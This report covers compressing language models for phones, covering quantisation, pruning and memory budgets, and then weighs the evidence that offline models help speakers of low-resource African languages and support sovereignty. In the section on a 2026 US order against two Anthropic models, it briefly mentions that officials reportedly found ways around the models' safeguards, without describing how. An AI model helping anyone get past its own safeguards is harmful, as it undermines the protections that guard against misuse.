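The weights are not all that a model keeps in memory. It also stores some numbers for every token of the text so far, to avoid recalculating them. sjl623 (2026), in *ggml-cpu : add STQ1_0 ternary quantization with ARM NEON vec_dot kernel*, proposed adding support for Tencent's 1.25-bit translator to llama.cpp, and a user who tried it posted the program's log. From the dimensions in that log, each token takes up 64 kilobytes:

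2 sets of numbers × 32 layers × 4 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 65,536 bytes

The translator's weights take up 440 megabytes of memory. A text of 4,096 tokens needs another 256 megabytes and intermediate results take 247, so the model needs nearly a gigabyte to run. A text of the maximum length, 262,144 tokens, would need 16 gigabytes on its own. The user's computer had less than that, and llama.cpp automatically lowered the limit.

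Power and heat limit how long a device can run at full speed. A typical phone battery holds 15 to 20 watt-hours, so a processor that draws five watts would empty it in three to four hours. Long before that, the phone slows its processor to avoid overheating, because it has no fan. Published speeds rarely reflect this slowdown. litert-community let its computer rest for at least five minutes before measuring the graphics processor, which gives a reliable figure for a first translation but not for the tenth minute of a conversation. Fetching data from memory uses a good part of the energy, so a smaller model usually also runs longer on a charge.

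### Storing each weight in fewer bits

Quantisation rounds a model's weights so that each one takes fewer bits. Four bits can represent 16 levels. If the levels are 0.05 apart, a weight of 0.32 is closest to the sixth level above zero. The file stores the number 6, and the program turns it back into 0.30 when it runs the model. The file stores the spacing, known as the scale, only once for each block of weights.

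Developers can round the weights of a finished model, usually with a small sample of text to help choose the levels. This is quick and works well down to about 4 bits. Below that, the rounding errors are so large that developers generally round the weights during further training, which lets the model adapt to the errors. *Hy-MT2* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes both methods. Tencent's team rounded the finished translator to make the 8-bit and 4-bit versions, and trained the 2-bit and 1.25-bit versions to imitate the original, a form of distillation.

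*Sherry* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to store model weights in 1.25 bits each. The method divides the weights into groups of four. In each group, it sets the weight closest to zero to exactly zero and keeps only the signs of the other three. For example, the group 0.30, −0.05, −0.20, 0.10 becomes +, 0, −, +. The zero can be in any of four places and the three signs can combine in eight ways, so there are 32 possible patterns. Five bits are exactly enough to label them, which works out to 1.25 bits for each of the four weights. To run the model, the program multiplies the signs by a scale, which is the average size of the weights that were kept. For this group alone, the scale would be 0.20, so the weights would become 0.20, 0, −0.20 and 0.20.

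The format suits cheap processors because multiplying by +1, 0 or −1 takes only addition and subtraction. Its groups of four weights also match the way these processors handle data. An earlier format, which packed three weights into five bits, took more space and was slower to unpack.

Training a model under this constraint is difficult. In Huang and colleagues' first attempts, the weights clustered around two values, and the model lost much of its ability to make fine distinctions. They solved this by adding the unrounded weights back into the calculation during training and gradually reducing their share to zero.

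The "zero accuracy loss" reported in the abstract of *Sherry* is relative to the best earlier method of the same kind, not to the original model. On five English tests of science and common sense, scores fell from 55.8% to 51.9% for a Llama model with one billion parameters and from 63.6% to 56.7% for one with three billion. Guessing would score about 35% on these tests, so the smaller model lost about a fifth of its advantage over guessing and the larger one about a quarter.

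### Why the 1.25-bit translator takes up 440 megabytes

By the memory formula, 1.8 billion weights at 1.25 bits each should take up 0.28 gigabytes. Tencent's file is more than 50% larger because the model averages 2.04 bits per weight, according to the log from the llama.cpp discussion, which lists the format of each part of the model.

| Part of the model | Weights | Bits per weight | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
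| The 32 layers | 1.54 billion | 1.31 | 253 MB |
| The vocabulary table | 0.25 billion | 6.56 | 203 MB |
| Total | 1.79 billion | 2.04 | 456 MB |

The vocabulary table holds 2,048 numbers for each of the model's 120,818 tokens. It contains 14% of the weights but takes up 44% of the file because Tencent stored it at more than 6 bits per weight. The model uses the table both to turn each incoming token into numbers and to score every candidate for the next token. Errors in it would affect every word, which is probably why Tencent compressed it less. The layers take 1.31 bits per weight instead of 1.25 because each block of 256 weights also needs a 16-bit scale.

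Units account for the rest. The total of 456 million bytes is about 435 megabytes if a megabyte means 1,048,576 bytes, as it often does in computing, and the tokeniser's word list adds a few more megabytes. The next version has the same dimensions, and kuotient's *Hy-MT2-1.8B · 1.25-bit · MLX* gives its file size as 462 million bytes, or 440 megabytes by the same definition.

So storing the layers in fewer bits shrinks the whole file proportionally less than it shrinks the layers. AngelSlim's *Hy-MT1.5 量化* ("Hy-MT1.5 quantisation") gives 574 megabytes for the 2-bit version. Going from 2 bits to 1.25 cuts the size of the layers by more than a third, but the file by less than a quarter. Models for many languages benefit least, because they need large vocabularies. Tiny Aya in the same format would take up about 0.9 gigabytes, and its vocabulary table would account for nearly half of that.

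A smaller file is not always faster, either. *Hy-MT2* reports that the 1.25-bit version runs 1.5 times as fast on an Apple A15, a phone chip, as the previous translator at 4 bits. The older model takes up more than a gigabyte, so by the bandwidth formula the new one should be more than twice as fast. Unpacking the five-bit groups apparently uses up some of the gain. When kuotient repacked the same weights into a plain 2-bit format, their size grew from 455 to 745 megabytes, but the model's speed on an Apple laptop chip rose from 136 to 150 tokens a second. The 1.25-bit format therefore makes most sense on devices that are short of memory.

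AngelSlim reports that the translator runs smoothly even on ordinary phones with limited memory, but the phones in its demonstrations had 8 or 16 gigabytes. The model needs about one gigabyte for texts of moderate length, so a phone with four could plausibly run it, though a demonstration on such a phone would be more convincing.

### What compression costs, and in which languages

AngelSlim describes the accuracy loss at 1.25 bits as minimal, but The Decoder's *Tencent's 440 MB AI model translates 33 languages offline on your phone* reports "no quality loss", apparently because it repeats *Sherry*'s comparison with other compressed models. AngelSlim's chart covers only translation into and out of Chinese.

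There is reason to expect a noticeable loss at 1.25 bits. The *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025) found that rounding the same translator to 4 bits caused "noticeable accuracy degradation", but rounding to 8 bits did almost no harm. *Hy-MT2* gives scores for the next version at precisions down to 2 bits. The score for translation among 33 languages fell from 79.2 to 76.3, and the score for following instructions about terms, style and format fell from 69.4 to 59.0. However, the 2-bit version did slightly better than the 4-bit one on two of the translation tests, presumably because Tencent's team had trained it for its format. Careful training can evidently make up for some of the missing bits.

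For the languages discussed here, how the loss is distributed across languages matters more than the average. *Hy-MT3* has the most useful figures because it scores the same translation models at several levels of compression on two groups of languages. The table shows how many points out of 100 each model lost compared with its 16-bit version.

| Model | Format | 33 main languages | 64 lower-resource languages |
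|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters | 8-bit | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| 1.8 billion parameters | 4-bit | 1.28 | 2.55 |
| 7 billion parameters | 4-bit | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 7 billion parameters | 2-bit | 0.99 | 1.79 |
| 30 billion parameters | 4-bit | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 30 billion parameters | 2-bit | 0.96 | 2.05 |

Compression harmed both groups of languages about equally when the harm was small, but when the main languages lost about a point, the others lost about two. One plausible explanation is that models are trained on less data in the other languages, so their performance there depends on small differences between weights, which rounding erases first.

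The comparison is an imperfect test of low-resource languages against English. The 64 languages that Tencent added include Swedish, Greek and Hungarian as well as Amharic and Somali, so the average may hide larger losses in the languages with the least text. Tencent also tested the 33 main languages in every combination, but the other 64 only with Chinese and English. A loss of two or three points is small compared with the difference between models. Before compression, the smallest translator was already 14 points behind the seven-billion-parameter one in the lower-resource languages.

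At 2 bits, the seven-billion-parameter translator takes up roughly two gigabytes and scores 87.6 in the lower-resource languages, while the smallest one takes up 3.6 gigabytes at 16 bits and scores 75.4. A developer with two gigabytes available should usually compress a larger model heavily instead of choosing a small one at full precision. On a phone, the larger model at 2 bits will be slower than the smallest one at 4 bits, because the processor has to read about twice as much data for each token.

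### Pruning a translator for African languages

Pruning makes a model smaller by removing whole parts of it. In *AfriNLLB*, Moslem, Wassie and Abebe (2026) pruned a 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for 200 languages. They wanted a faster model for ten African languages, including Hausa, Amharic, Lingala and Wolof.

The original model has 12 encoder layers, which process the source sentence, and 12 decoder layers, which generate the translation. After a first round of fine-tuning, the team removed each decoder layer in turn and measured how much worse the translations became. They deleted the layer whose removal did the least harm, then repeated the process until four were gone. Because the deletions damaged the model, they fine-tuned it again on both human translations and 568,000 sentences translated by a 3.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB-200. Finally,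 they stored the weights at 16 bits instead of 32.

The table compares the result with the full-size model after the same kind of fine-tuning. COMET is a score from a model trained to predict human ratings of translations, and chrF++ is a variant of chrF. The English rows show average scores across nine African languages, Arabic, French, Portuguese and Spanish.

| Direction | chrF++, full size | chrF++, compressed | COMET, full size | COMET, compressed |
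|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into English | 57.6 | 57.0 | 71.9 | 71.2 |
| From English | 50.0 | 50.1 | 70.9 | 70.4 |
| Lingala and Wolof into French | 40.5 | 40.2 | 18.5 | 14.5 |
| French into Lingala and Wolof | 35.7 | 35.1 | 21.3 | 20.0 |

Most of the losses are under a point. The exceptions are all COMET scores for the Lingala and Wolof pairs, which had the least training material. After filtering, the team had only 1,948 sentence pairs for Lingala and French, compared with about 162,000 for Afrikaans and English. This matches the pattern in Tencent's results, but the evidence is weak. Even the full-size model gets a very low COMET score in these directions, and chrF++ hardly changed, so the problem may be with COMET itself. Lingala speakers could settle the question by reading the translations.

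The compressed model took 57% less time than the original, which Moslem and colleagues call "57% faster", and translated about 2.4 times as much text per second. Most of the gain came from the switch to 16 bits, since pruning alone cut the time by a fifth at most. They measured this on a server's graphics card, so the speed on a phone could be quite different.

Pruning also barely shrank the model, which still has 548 million parameters. At 16 bits it takes up 1.1 gigabytes, more than twice as much as Tencent's translator, which has over three times as many parameters. Storing AfriNLLB at 8 or 4 bits is the obvious next step, though the results from *Hy-MT3* suggest checking Lingala and Wolof separately. AfriNLLB also has competition. According to *No internet, no problem* (Udinmwen, 2026), the cryptocurrency company Tether released free offline translation models in September 2026 that bring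 19 African languages to phones and laptops.

### General models for phones and laptops

For a general assistant on a phone, the leading open choices in 2026 are the smallest versions of Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5. In IEEE Spectrum's *Small AI models gain traction around the world* (2026), the engineer Marcelo Rovai calls both "fantastic" for small AI. Qwen3.5-4B, which beat Tiny Aya in mathematics and factual knowledge, needs about two gigabytes when quantized to 4 bits.

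Somewhat larger models need a laptop. Many of them use a design called mixture of experts, which has many alternative blocks of weights and uses only a few of them for each token. Gemma4-26B-A4B stores 26 billion parameters but uses only about four billion for each token. At 4 bits per parameter, it needs 13 gigabytes of memory, but the processor reads only about two gigabytes for each token. A laptop with a memory bandwidth of 100 gigabytes a second could therefore generate up to 50 tokens a second with this model, compared with about six with the ordinary 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4.

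The scores below, from *Hy-MT3*, are for translation between English and the 64 lower-resource languages. Unlike the translation models, the general models could reason before answering. The memory and device columns are estimates from the formula.

| Model | Type | Weights at 4 bits | Device | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E2B | General | 1 GB or more | Phone | 64.1 |
| Gemma4-E4B | General | 2 GB or more | Phone with 8 GB of memory | 69.8 |
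| Hy-MT3-1.8B | Translation | About 1 GB | Phone | 77.4 |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | General | 13 GB | Laptop with 24 GB | 87.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | General | 17.5 GB | Laptop with 32 GB | 88.7 |
| Hy-MT3-7B | Translation | 3.5 GB | Phone with 12 GB | 90.4 |
| Gemma4-31B | General | 15.5 GB | Graphics card with 24 GB | 90.5 |

For these languages, moving from a phone to a good laptop improves a general model by about 20 points. A specialised translator closes that gap on a phone, but it is much worse at following instructions. In a *Hy-MT2* test where the user adds instructions over three turns, the 1.8-billion-parameter translator followed 36% of them by the third turn, compared with 64% for Gemma4-E2B and 72% for Gemma4-E4B. When litert-community asked the same translator for the opposite of "hot", it answered "Cool".

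Many people's phones cannot run even the models made for phones. IEEE Spectrum cites an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that slightly more than a third of the smartphones shipped in 2025 could run generative AI, and that the share would reach 45% by the end of 2026. These figures cover only new phones, so the share among phones already in use must be lower, especially where people keep them for years or buy them second-hand.

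### A 50-dollar board and a list of words

Rovai also showed IEEE Spectrum a much cheaper device, the Arduino UNO Q, a circuit board that has a Qualcomm chip, costs 50 US dollars and draws three watts. It runs a language model that analyses sensor data to find tiny pools of water where mosquitoes might breed. Arduino sells the board with two or four gigabytes of memory, which limits it to models of perhaps two or three billion parameters at 4 bits each.

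Three watts is low for a computer, but a board running all day in a field would use 72 watt-hours, or about four phone batteries, so it would need a solar panel or would have to sleep most of the time. The system trades breadth and speed for a low price. How much accuracy it loses is unknown, because Rovai presented it as a recent experiment, without figures for how many pools it finds or misses. The task also may not need a language model. Another project in the same article detects diseased cashew plants from photographs on board a drone, and a small image classifier is normally enough for that kind of work.

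Recognising a fixed set of spoken words takes far less memory still. The African speech models that transcribe free speech need at least a gigabyte. Fendji estimates that Model as a Library, his proposed system for filling in forms by voice, would fit into 46 to 202 kilobytes. Even the upper figure is less than a two-thousandth of the size of Tencent's translator.

The system would use a shared network, trained once on speech in many languages, to turn each recording into a list of numbers. To add a word, a field worker records local speakers saying it, typically five to ten times, and the device stores the average of the resulting lists. This takes about 512 bytes per word and no further training. When someone answers a question, the device compares the new recording with each stored average and picks the closest. If the closest match is below a set similarity threshold, the device rejects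 the answer.

Suppose the question is which crop a farmer planted, and the match threshold is 0.80. An answer that scores 0.91 for "maize" and 0.62 for "millet" goes into the form as maize. If the best match is 0.70, the form stays blank and the farmer can try again. Fendji suggests converting the multiple-choice questions in existing survey tools such as KoboToolbox into this format.

Such a system cannot generate text, so it cannot make up an answer that nobody recorded. It can still mistake one word for another, and a wrong crop or symptom in a survey may do harm. Raising the threshold reduces these errors but makes the device reject more correct answers. Numbers are also a problem because people can say far more of them than anyone could record in advance, and Fendji leaves this problem unsolved. The system also cannot answer a question or handle any request outside its list.

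Fendji has not built the system yet. He derived its sizes and response times from published measurements of similar networks. The response times are 20 to 60 milliseconds on an Android phone and about 160 milliseconds on a microcontroller. The system would very likely fit and respond quickly, but these figures don't measure how often it would recognise the right word in a noisy market.

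## What these models do for access, and who controls them

A small model that fits on a phone is worth the effort only if it gives the phone's owner something that a hosted model does not. Supporters usually argue that hosted models work worse in low-resource languages than in English; that price, poor connections and privacy worries keep many speakers from using hosted models at all; that a small model running nearby does the job well enough; and that people who have one use it and are better off. Any of these claims could be false on its own, and the evidence gets weaker from the first to the last. Control is a separate argument, because a community may prefer a weaker model that nobody else can switch off.

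### The gap between English and African languages

AfroBench-Lite is a set of tests in English and 14 African languages, including Swahili, Hausa, Amharic and Wolof. Its seven tasks include sorting texts by topic, reading comprehension, mathematics and translation. Azime and colleagues collected these average scores for models from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Access | English | African languages | Gap |
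|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Hosted | 81.0 | 67.0 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Hosted | 79.7 | 66.5 | 13.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Open | 79.5 | 52.6 | 26.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Open | 80.6 | 43.5 | 37.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Open | 70.0 | 39.6 | 30.4 |
| Lugha-Llama 8B | Open, adapted to African languages | 31.3 | 21.0 | 10.3 |

The gap depends heavily on the task. GPT-4.1 lost only three points at recognising what a user wants, but more than 22 in mathematics. The averages are also only approximate. In English reading comprehension, GPT-4.1 scored an implausibly low 73.9, while the much weaker Gemma 2 9B scored 93.7. Perhaps the scoring program failed to recognise some of GPT-4.1's answers. If so, both of its averages are too low, and the true gap could be wider or narrower than 14 points.

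Nobody seems to have published AfroBench-Lite scores for the models of late 2026. The nearest substitute is Sahara, another benchmark for African languages, which has a leaderboard maintained by UBC NLP, a research group at the University of British Columbia. By March 2026 Gemini 3 Pro led it with 55.7, compared with 48.3 for GPT-5.1, 36.0 for GPT-4.1 and 28.1 for Gemma 3 27B. Sahara has no English scores for comparison, but it shows how fast the hosted models have improved. The progress is uneven. The overall score averages four parts, and Gemini 3 Pro beat GPT-4.1 by 28 and 39 points in two of them but by only five and seven in the others. Tencent's scores for GPT-6.1 Sol suggest that the best hosted models now translate smaller languages almost as well as larger ones. Hosted models plainly served speakers of smaller languages badly in 2024, but this is becoming less true.

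The access argument also doesn't support open models in general. *AfroBench* (2023, later revised to include newer models) found that large open models came within two to five points of hosted ones in English, but that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Gemma 2 27B by more than 20 points in African languages. People whom a hosted model serves poorly will usually do worse with a general open model, so any advantage has to come from specialisation. Specialisation doesn't always help, since Lugha-Llama came last even though its makers had adapted it to African languages. Its English score is nearly as poor, so it may just be bad at following test instructions.

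### Price, connection and privacy

The best recent figures on who can get online come from the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026).

| | Low-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| People who used the internet in 2024 | About 25% | 93% |
| Adults with a mobile phone of any kind in 2024 | 63% | 95% |
| Price of a typical smartphone, as a share of monthly income | About 60% | About 4% |
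| Internet users who had adopted ChatGPT by April 2025 | 0.7% | Nearly 25% |

The last row includes only people who were already online, so lack of a connection cannot explain the difference. Language, price and not knowing what the tools are for must explain some of it. About 3.1 billion of the 3.4 billion people without mobile internet live within reach of a mobile broadband signal, so coverage is not the main obstacle to getting online. Many of them cannot afford to use it. In low-income countries, a fixed broadband subscription with five gigabytes of data costs 29% of an average monthly income.

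An offline model can answer questions without using data, but downloading it can be expensive. Tiny Aya at 4 bits takes up 1.7 gigabytes, which would cost about a tenth of a month's income to download at that broadband price. A typed question and its answer need perhaps ten kilobytes, so the same data would carry about 170,000 exchanges with a hosted model, whatever a gigabyte costs. Downloading a local model therefore practically never saves money on typed questions. If each exchange includes a one-megabyte photograph, the break-even point falls to 1,700 exchanges, which a busy clinic could reach. People can also copy the file from another phone or a memory card, which uses no data.

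Hosted models cost more to use in some languages because their tokenisers split the same text into more tokens. *The African Language Tax*, a 2026 comparison of tokenisers, reports that with one OpenAI tokeniser, Hausa needs 1.35 times as many tokens as English, Swahili 1.54, Zulu 2.26 and Amharic 7.37. This hardly matters any more for simple uses. The World Bank reports that the price of output from a model as capable as the first ChatGPT fell from about $20 to a few cents per million tokens between 2022 and 2024. At five cents, an answer that takes 500 tokens in English would take about 3,700 in Amharic and cost about a fiftieth of a US cent. The strongest models cost far more, so the difference still matters to Amharic speakers who use them.

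A more serious objection is that local models need better phones than hosted ones do. A hosted model can answer over an ordinary voice call or text message because the computing happens elsewhere, while a language model on the device needs a more powerful smartphone than most people have. Women in low- and middle-income countries are 13% less likely than men to own a smartphone, so a service that requires one is available to fewer women. In low-income countries, fewer than half of people have electricity at home, and a model that uses the processor heavily also drains the battery. A large model that people can call or text may therefore reach more of the poorest users than a small one in an app. Cheaper phones would make both kinds of model more accessible. After Kenya removed its 16% value added tax on handsets, purchases more than tripled.

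Privacy is the benefit with the least evidence behind it. In a World Bank survey of firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, those without AI mostly cited lack of knowledge and high cost. Privacy and security were among the possible answers but not the leading ones. The survey covered formal businesses with at least five employees, not patients or farmers. A hospital or bank has a stronger reason to care about privacy, because running an open model on its own machines lets it keep records in the country. For an individual, the benefit depends on who might see the conversation. On a shared household phone, a local model keeps a conversation from a foreign company but not from a husband or parent.

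### When a small model is good enough

Swahili Gemma 1B is typical of what supporters have in mind. Crane AI Labs, a Ugandan company, fine-tuned Google's one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on machine-generated text and corrections from local language experts. It then compressed the result for laptops and for its phone app, TANO. Anyone can also download the model and run it without the app by following the instructions on Crane AI Labs' *Swahili Gemma 1B* page. According to Google DeepMind's *Swahili Gemma 1B from Crane AI Labs bridges the gap*, the model reaches 94% of the performance of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

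That figure is for translation from English into Swahili, on metrics that compare wording with a reference text. Telling a student why leaves are green takes factual knowledge, where small models are weakest, and Google's page has no test of facts, reasoning or answers to real questions. Swahili is also one of the best-documented African languages, so the result may not carry over to others. It is good evidence that a phone can hold a useful English-to-Swahili translator, but weak evidence that it can hold a general tutor or health adviser.

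The case for narrower tools is stronger, because their makers can test the single task they perform. The World Bank cites Nuru, an app that diagnoses crop disease from a photograph of a leaf. It runs offline on a phone and was more accurate than agricultural extension officers, the advisers farmers would otherwise ask. A small model fine-tuned to detect hate speech on Nigerian Twitter also beat a far larger one.

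Another of its examples, Cough Against TB, comes from the Indian organisation Wadhwani AI and screens people for tuberculosis from the sound of a cough. It flagged nine in ten people who had the disease. Whether that is good enough depends on the share of healthy people it flags by mistake, which the World Bank does not give. Suppose 1,000 people come to a clinic and 20 of them have tuberculosis. The app would find 18 and miss two. If it also flagged three in ten of the others, the clinic would run 294 needless confirmatory tests. If it flagged one in 20, the clinic would run 49. A rich hospital could handle either number of extra tests, but a rural clinic with few test kits could not.

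An AI tool that is accurate in the laboratory may work less well in a clinic. One tool that screened photographs for diabetic eye disease rejected more than a fifth of the images nurses took, because the lighting differed from that in its training images. It ran on a distant server, and uploads that had taken seconds in testing took more than a minute. In one clinic, the connection failed for two hours in one day. An offline version would have removed the upload delays but would still have rejected the photographs.

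### Who uses these tools, and what they gain

The World Bank has become the most prominent supporter of what it calls small AI. Its *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) describes practical, affordable tools for everyday devices and specific local problems. Through its programme, the Bank works to lower policy barriers and helps private companies test and expand such tools, with attention to the infrastructure and skills the tools require. In the Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), chief economist Indermit Gill argued that poor countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit.

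The World Bank's definition of small AI covers not only small models but also a large model in a distant data centre, if people can reach it from a basic phone. The difference between the two matters for the evidence because the five applications the Bank presents run in very different ways.

| Application | Purpose | Where the model runs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuru | Crop disease | Small model on the phone | Accuracy compared with extension officers |
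| Cough Against TB | Tuberculosis screening | Small model on the phone | Share of cases it flagged |
| PROMPTS | Questions from mothers | Small model on its own server, by text | Randomised trial of an earlier version |
| Rori | Mathematics tutoring | Large model in the cloud, by text | Randomised trial of test scores |
| Ask Viamo Anything | Spoken questions | Large model in the cloud, by voice call | No outcome study cited |

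There is evidence that the two tools that run offline are accurate, but not that they improve patients' health or farmers' harvests. A correct diagnosis does not help a farmer who cannot buy the treatment. The two tools tested in randomised trials do not run on the user's phone, and the PROMPTS trial did not test the kind of language model that PROMPTS uses now.

PROMPTS is a text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers in Kenya, run by the non-profit Jacaranda Health. *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* describes a trial of the service in 40 health facilities. The trial could not have tested UlizaLlama, a Swahili model adapted from Meta's Llama, because it ran from November 2021 to August 2022, before Meta had released any version of Llama. The World Bank's account could easily mislead readers on this point, since it mentions the trial right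 after explaining that PROMPTS answers questions with UlizaLlama. Context, a news outlet, later reported that the service was still sending pre-written automated replies and was about to add the model.

The trial's results were also mixed. Women learned more about pregnancy and the weeks after birth, prepared better and changed some health behaviours, but they were no more likely to seek care for danger signs. Jacaranda's programme also trained and mentored nurses, according to the same research team's *Impact of a long-term mentorship program for childbirth providers*, so the messages may not explain all of the improvement. AI4D, which promotes AI for development, reports more favourable results. It credits PROMPTS with a 20% rise in prenatal check-ups and twice as much use of family planning after birth, and says that 90% of high-risk cases now get to hospital. Those figures may be right,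 but without a comparison group they cannot show what the language model added.

*Demo: Building Maternal Health LLMs for Low-Resource Settings* reports that the newer system, UlizaMama, which is built on Llama 3, answers more than 12,000 questions a day in Kenya, with an automated auditor checking the quality of its answers. That usage shows real demand, which many pilot projects never attract. It is still unknown whether the answers make mothers or babies healthier, and finding out would take a trial of the current version.

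Rori has the best result of the five. Pupils in Ghana used it for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months, at about five dollars each. Their mathematics scores rose by 0.36 standard deviations, which the World Bank describes as roughly a year of learning. That conversion is loose, because elsewhere in the same report the World Bank counts one standard deviation as at least 4.7 years of schooling, which would make Rori's gain 1.7 years. The average gain across six AI tutoring experiments in five countries was smaller, at 0.12 standard deviations, and the World Bank warns that small pilot studies tend to overstate effects. In Türkiye, students who practised with an ordinary chatbot did slightly worse than others once they lost access to it. Rori combines scripted lessons with a large cloud model, so its success supports the case for cheap access by text message but does not show that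 a small model on a phone would teach as well.

A tool can also harm the people it was meant for, even when they use it willingly. In a Kenyan trial, small business owners got advice from an assistant that used GPT-4. Businesses that were already doing well improved, while weaker ones did worse, apparently because the stronger owners were better at choosing which advice to follow. This problem is likely to be worse for local models, since a smaller model with patchier knowledge would give more bad advice.

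Good trials are rare across the field. One review of health research screened more than 280,000 papers and found nearly 10,000 about AI interventions. Only 57 of those tested a tool for frontline care with real patients and providers in poor settings, and only 17 of the 57 measured the tool's effect on health, cost, or the quality or amount of care.

Crane's evidence is at an even earlier stage. Google DeepMind lists partners, including the telecoms company MTN, Ugandan banks and government ministries, and beta testers, including teachers, health workers and farmers. It quotes a student who calls offline homework help in Luganda "a game-changer", but it doesn't report how many people use the app regularly or measure what anyone learned. It also repeats Crane's estimate that 3.8 billion people in sub-Saharan Africa rely on cheap mobile devices, which is about three times the region's population.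 These gaps don't show that the app fails. Crane has kept developing its models, and Featherless' *CraneAILabs/edu-ganda-gemma-e2b-v5* (2026) describes an offline Luganda assistant, published in September 2026, that helps teachers of the first three primary years plan lessons and practise phonics. An assistant for teachers is easier to evaluate than a general chatbot, because a trial could compare pupils' reading in classes with and without it.

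### When Washington cut off access

A useful definition of AI sovereignty is the ability to keep a model, alter it and go on using it, whatever its original maker or a foreign government decides. This is more useful than the sense common in AI policy, where sovereignty often means little more than having a national model. Users of a hosted model can't be certain of being able to keep it, alter it or go on using it, as Anthropic's customers found out in June 2026.

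Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered it to bar foreign nationals from both models. Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*). The order applied to foreigners anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic called the order disproportionate and disabled both models for everyone, including Americans (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models marks a reversal*).

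The department began easing the restrictions on 26 June, when it let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). It lifted them entirely on 30 June, 18 days after Anthropic had withdrawn both models, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). In return, MeriTalk reports, Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse and cooperate more closely with the government. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

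The order probably did little direct harm to the users this report is about. It covered two new and powerful models, so a maternal health service that used an older one would not have been affected. But it shows that a government can remove a hosted model worldwide within days, for reasons unrelated to most of its users. Nobody could have done that to Swahili Gemma, because copies are already on people's phones. A government could still stop a company from publishing its next open model.

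Companies withdraw and replace models far more often than governments block them, so this may be the stronger practical reason to keep a copy. The World Bank notes that even consecutive versions of the same model can respond differently to the same prompt. A clinic that has checked a hosted model's answers in Luganda must check them again whenever the provider changes the model. With downloaded weights, the clinic decides when to change, and its test results remain valid until then.

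Developers who have a model's weights may still depend on foreign companies to reach users, because many of these tools run through messaging apps those companies own. In 2025 a Nigerian tribunal upheld a 220-million-dollar fine against Meta for breaking consumer, data protection and privacy laws, and Meta said it might leave the country. If it did, an assistant that worked through WhatsApp could lose its users even if its model ran on a server in Lagos. An offline app like TANO is less exposed to this risk, an advantage that comes from the model's small size and not from openness alone.

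### Building on American and Chinese models

Most local projects start from someone else's model. Crane uses Google's Gemma. Jacaranda uses Meta's Llama, and so does Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America developed by nearly 200 people from more than 60 institutions in 15 countries. Sailor, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, builds on Qwen from the Chinese company Alibaba, and researchers have adapted a Qwen speech model to three Nigerian languages.

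This is a weaker kind of dependence than renting a hosted model. If Google stopped publishing Gemma, Crane could keep its models and go on adapting them, but it could not decide how the base model works, including how it splits text into tokens. *The African Language Tax* reports that Amharic needs 9.7 times as many tokens as English with Llama 3.1's tokeniser, but only 2.5 times as many with Gemma 4's. At the same number of tokens per second, Llama 3.1 would therefore take almost four times as long as Gemma 4 to write the same Amharic sentence. Meta chose Llama 3.1's tokeniser, presumably without thinking much about Amharic, and everyone who builds on the model inherits it. Changing a finished model's tokeniser is possible but requires a good deal of retraining.

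The other weak point is the supply of new base models. According to the World Bank, the share of newly released "notable" models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020. A language project can keep an old model, but its users will compare it with the newest hosted assistants. Within two or three years they may prefer a hosted one, even if it is expensive and sometimes unavailable, and the project's control over its own model would then matter little. For now this is mostly a risk, since Google and Alibaba both released strong small models in 2026.

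Training from scratch avoids the problem but costs much more for a general model. India's government chose Sarvam AI to build national models and gave it more than 4,000 Nvidia H100 chips for six months. At three dollars an hour per chip, this would cost over 50 million dollars, which Malawi could not easily pay. Sarvam launched models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters in February 2026. Small teams have full control over the much cheaper models they train from scratch, such as InkubaLM or the Kazakh ones, but these models do far less. For most languages, the realistic choice is between a capable model built on a foreign base model and a home-grown model for a few narrow tasks. Keeping copies of several base models from different countries would reduce the risk at almost no cost.

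### Who owns a community's language data

Models learn a language from recordings and texts produced by its speakers, who seldom have any say in how this material is used. In Malawi, the National Language Data Trust, a partnership between the World Bank and the country's research and education network, takes account of the rights of media houses and public agencies by signing licensing agreements with them. Its 15 agreements raised the available Chichewa audio from about 35 hours to more than 10,000, at a preliminary cost of less than ten dollars an hour. The best-supplied language in the African speech recognition study had 190 hours of training material. The two figures are not fully comparable because speech recognisers also need transcripts, but the increase in audio is still very large for about 100,000 dollars.

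Researchers may use the material for non-commercial purposes, and the trust plans to charge companies a subscription and give a share to those who created the content. The World Bank's claim that the model leaves control with language communities is only partly true. The agreements are with broadcasters and agencies, and a farmer who spoke on a radio programme ten years ago, for example, has no vote in the trust.

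More than 2,500 Māori speakers in New Zealand contributed recordings for a speech recogniser in te reo, the Māori language, under a community licence called the Kaitiakitanga License. The tool's developer may use the recordings only for the benefit of Māori people, and may not use them for surveillance, tracking or discrimination. The licence also limits other organisations that want to build Māori datasets or language models from the recordings.

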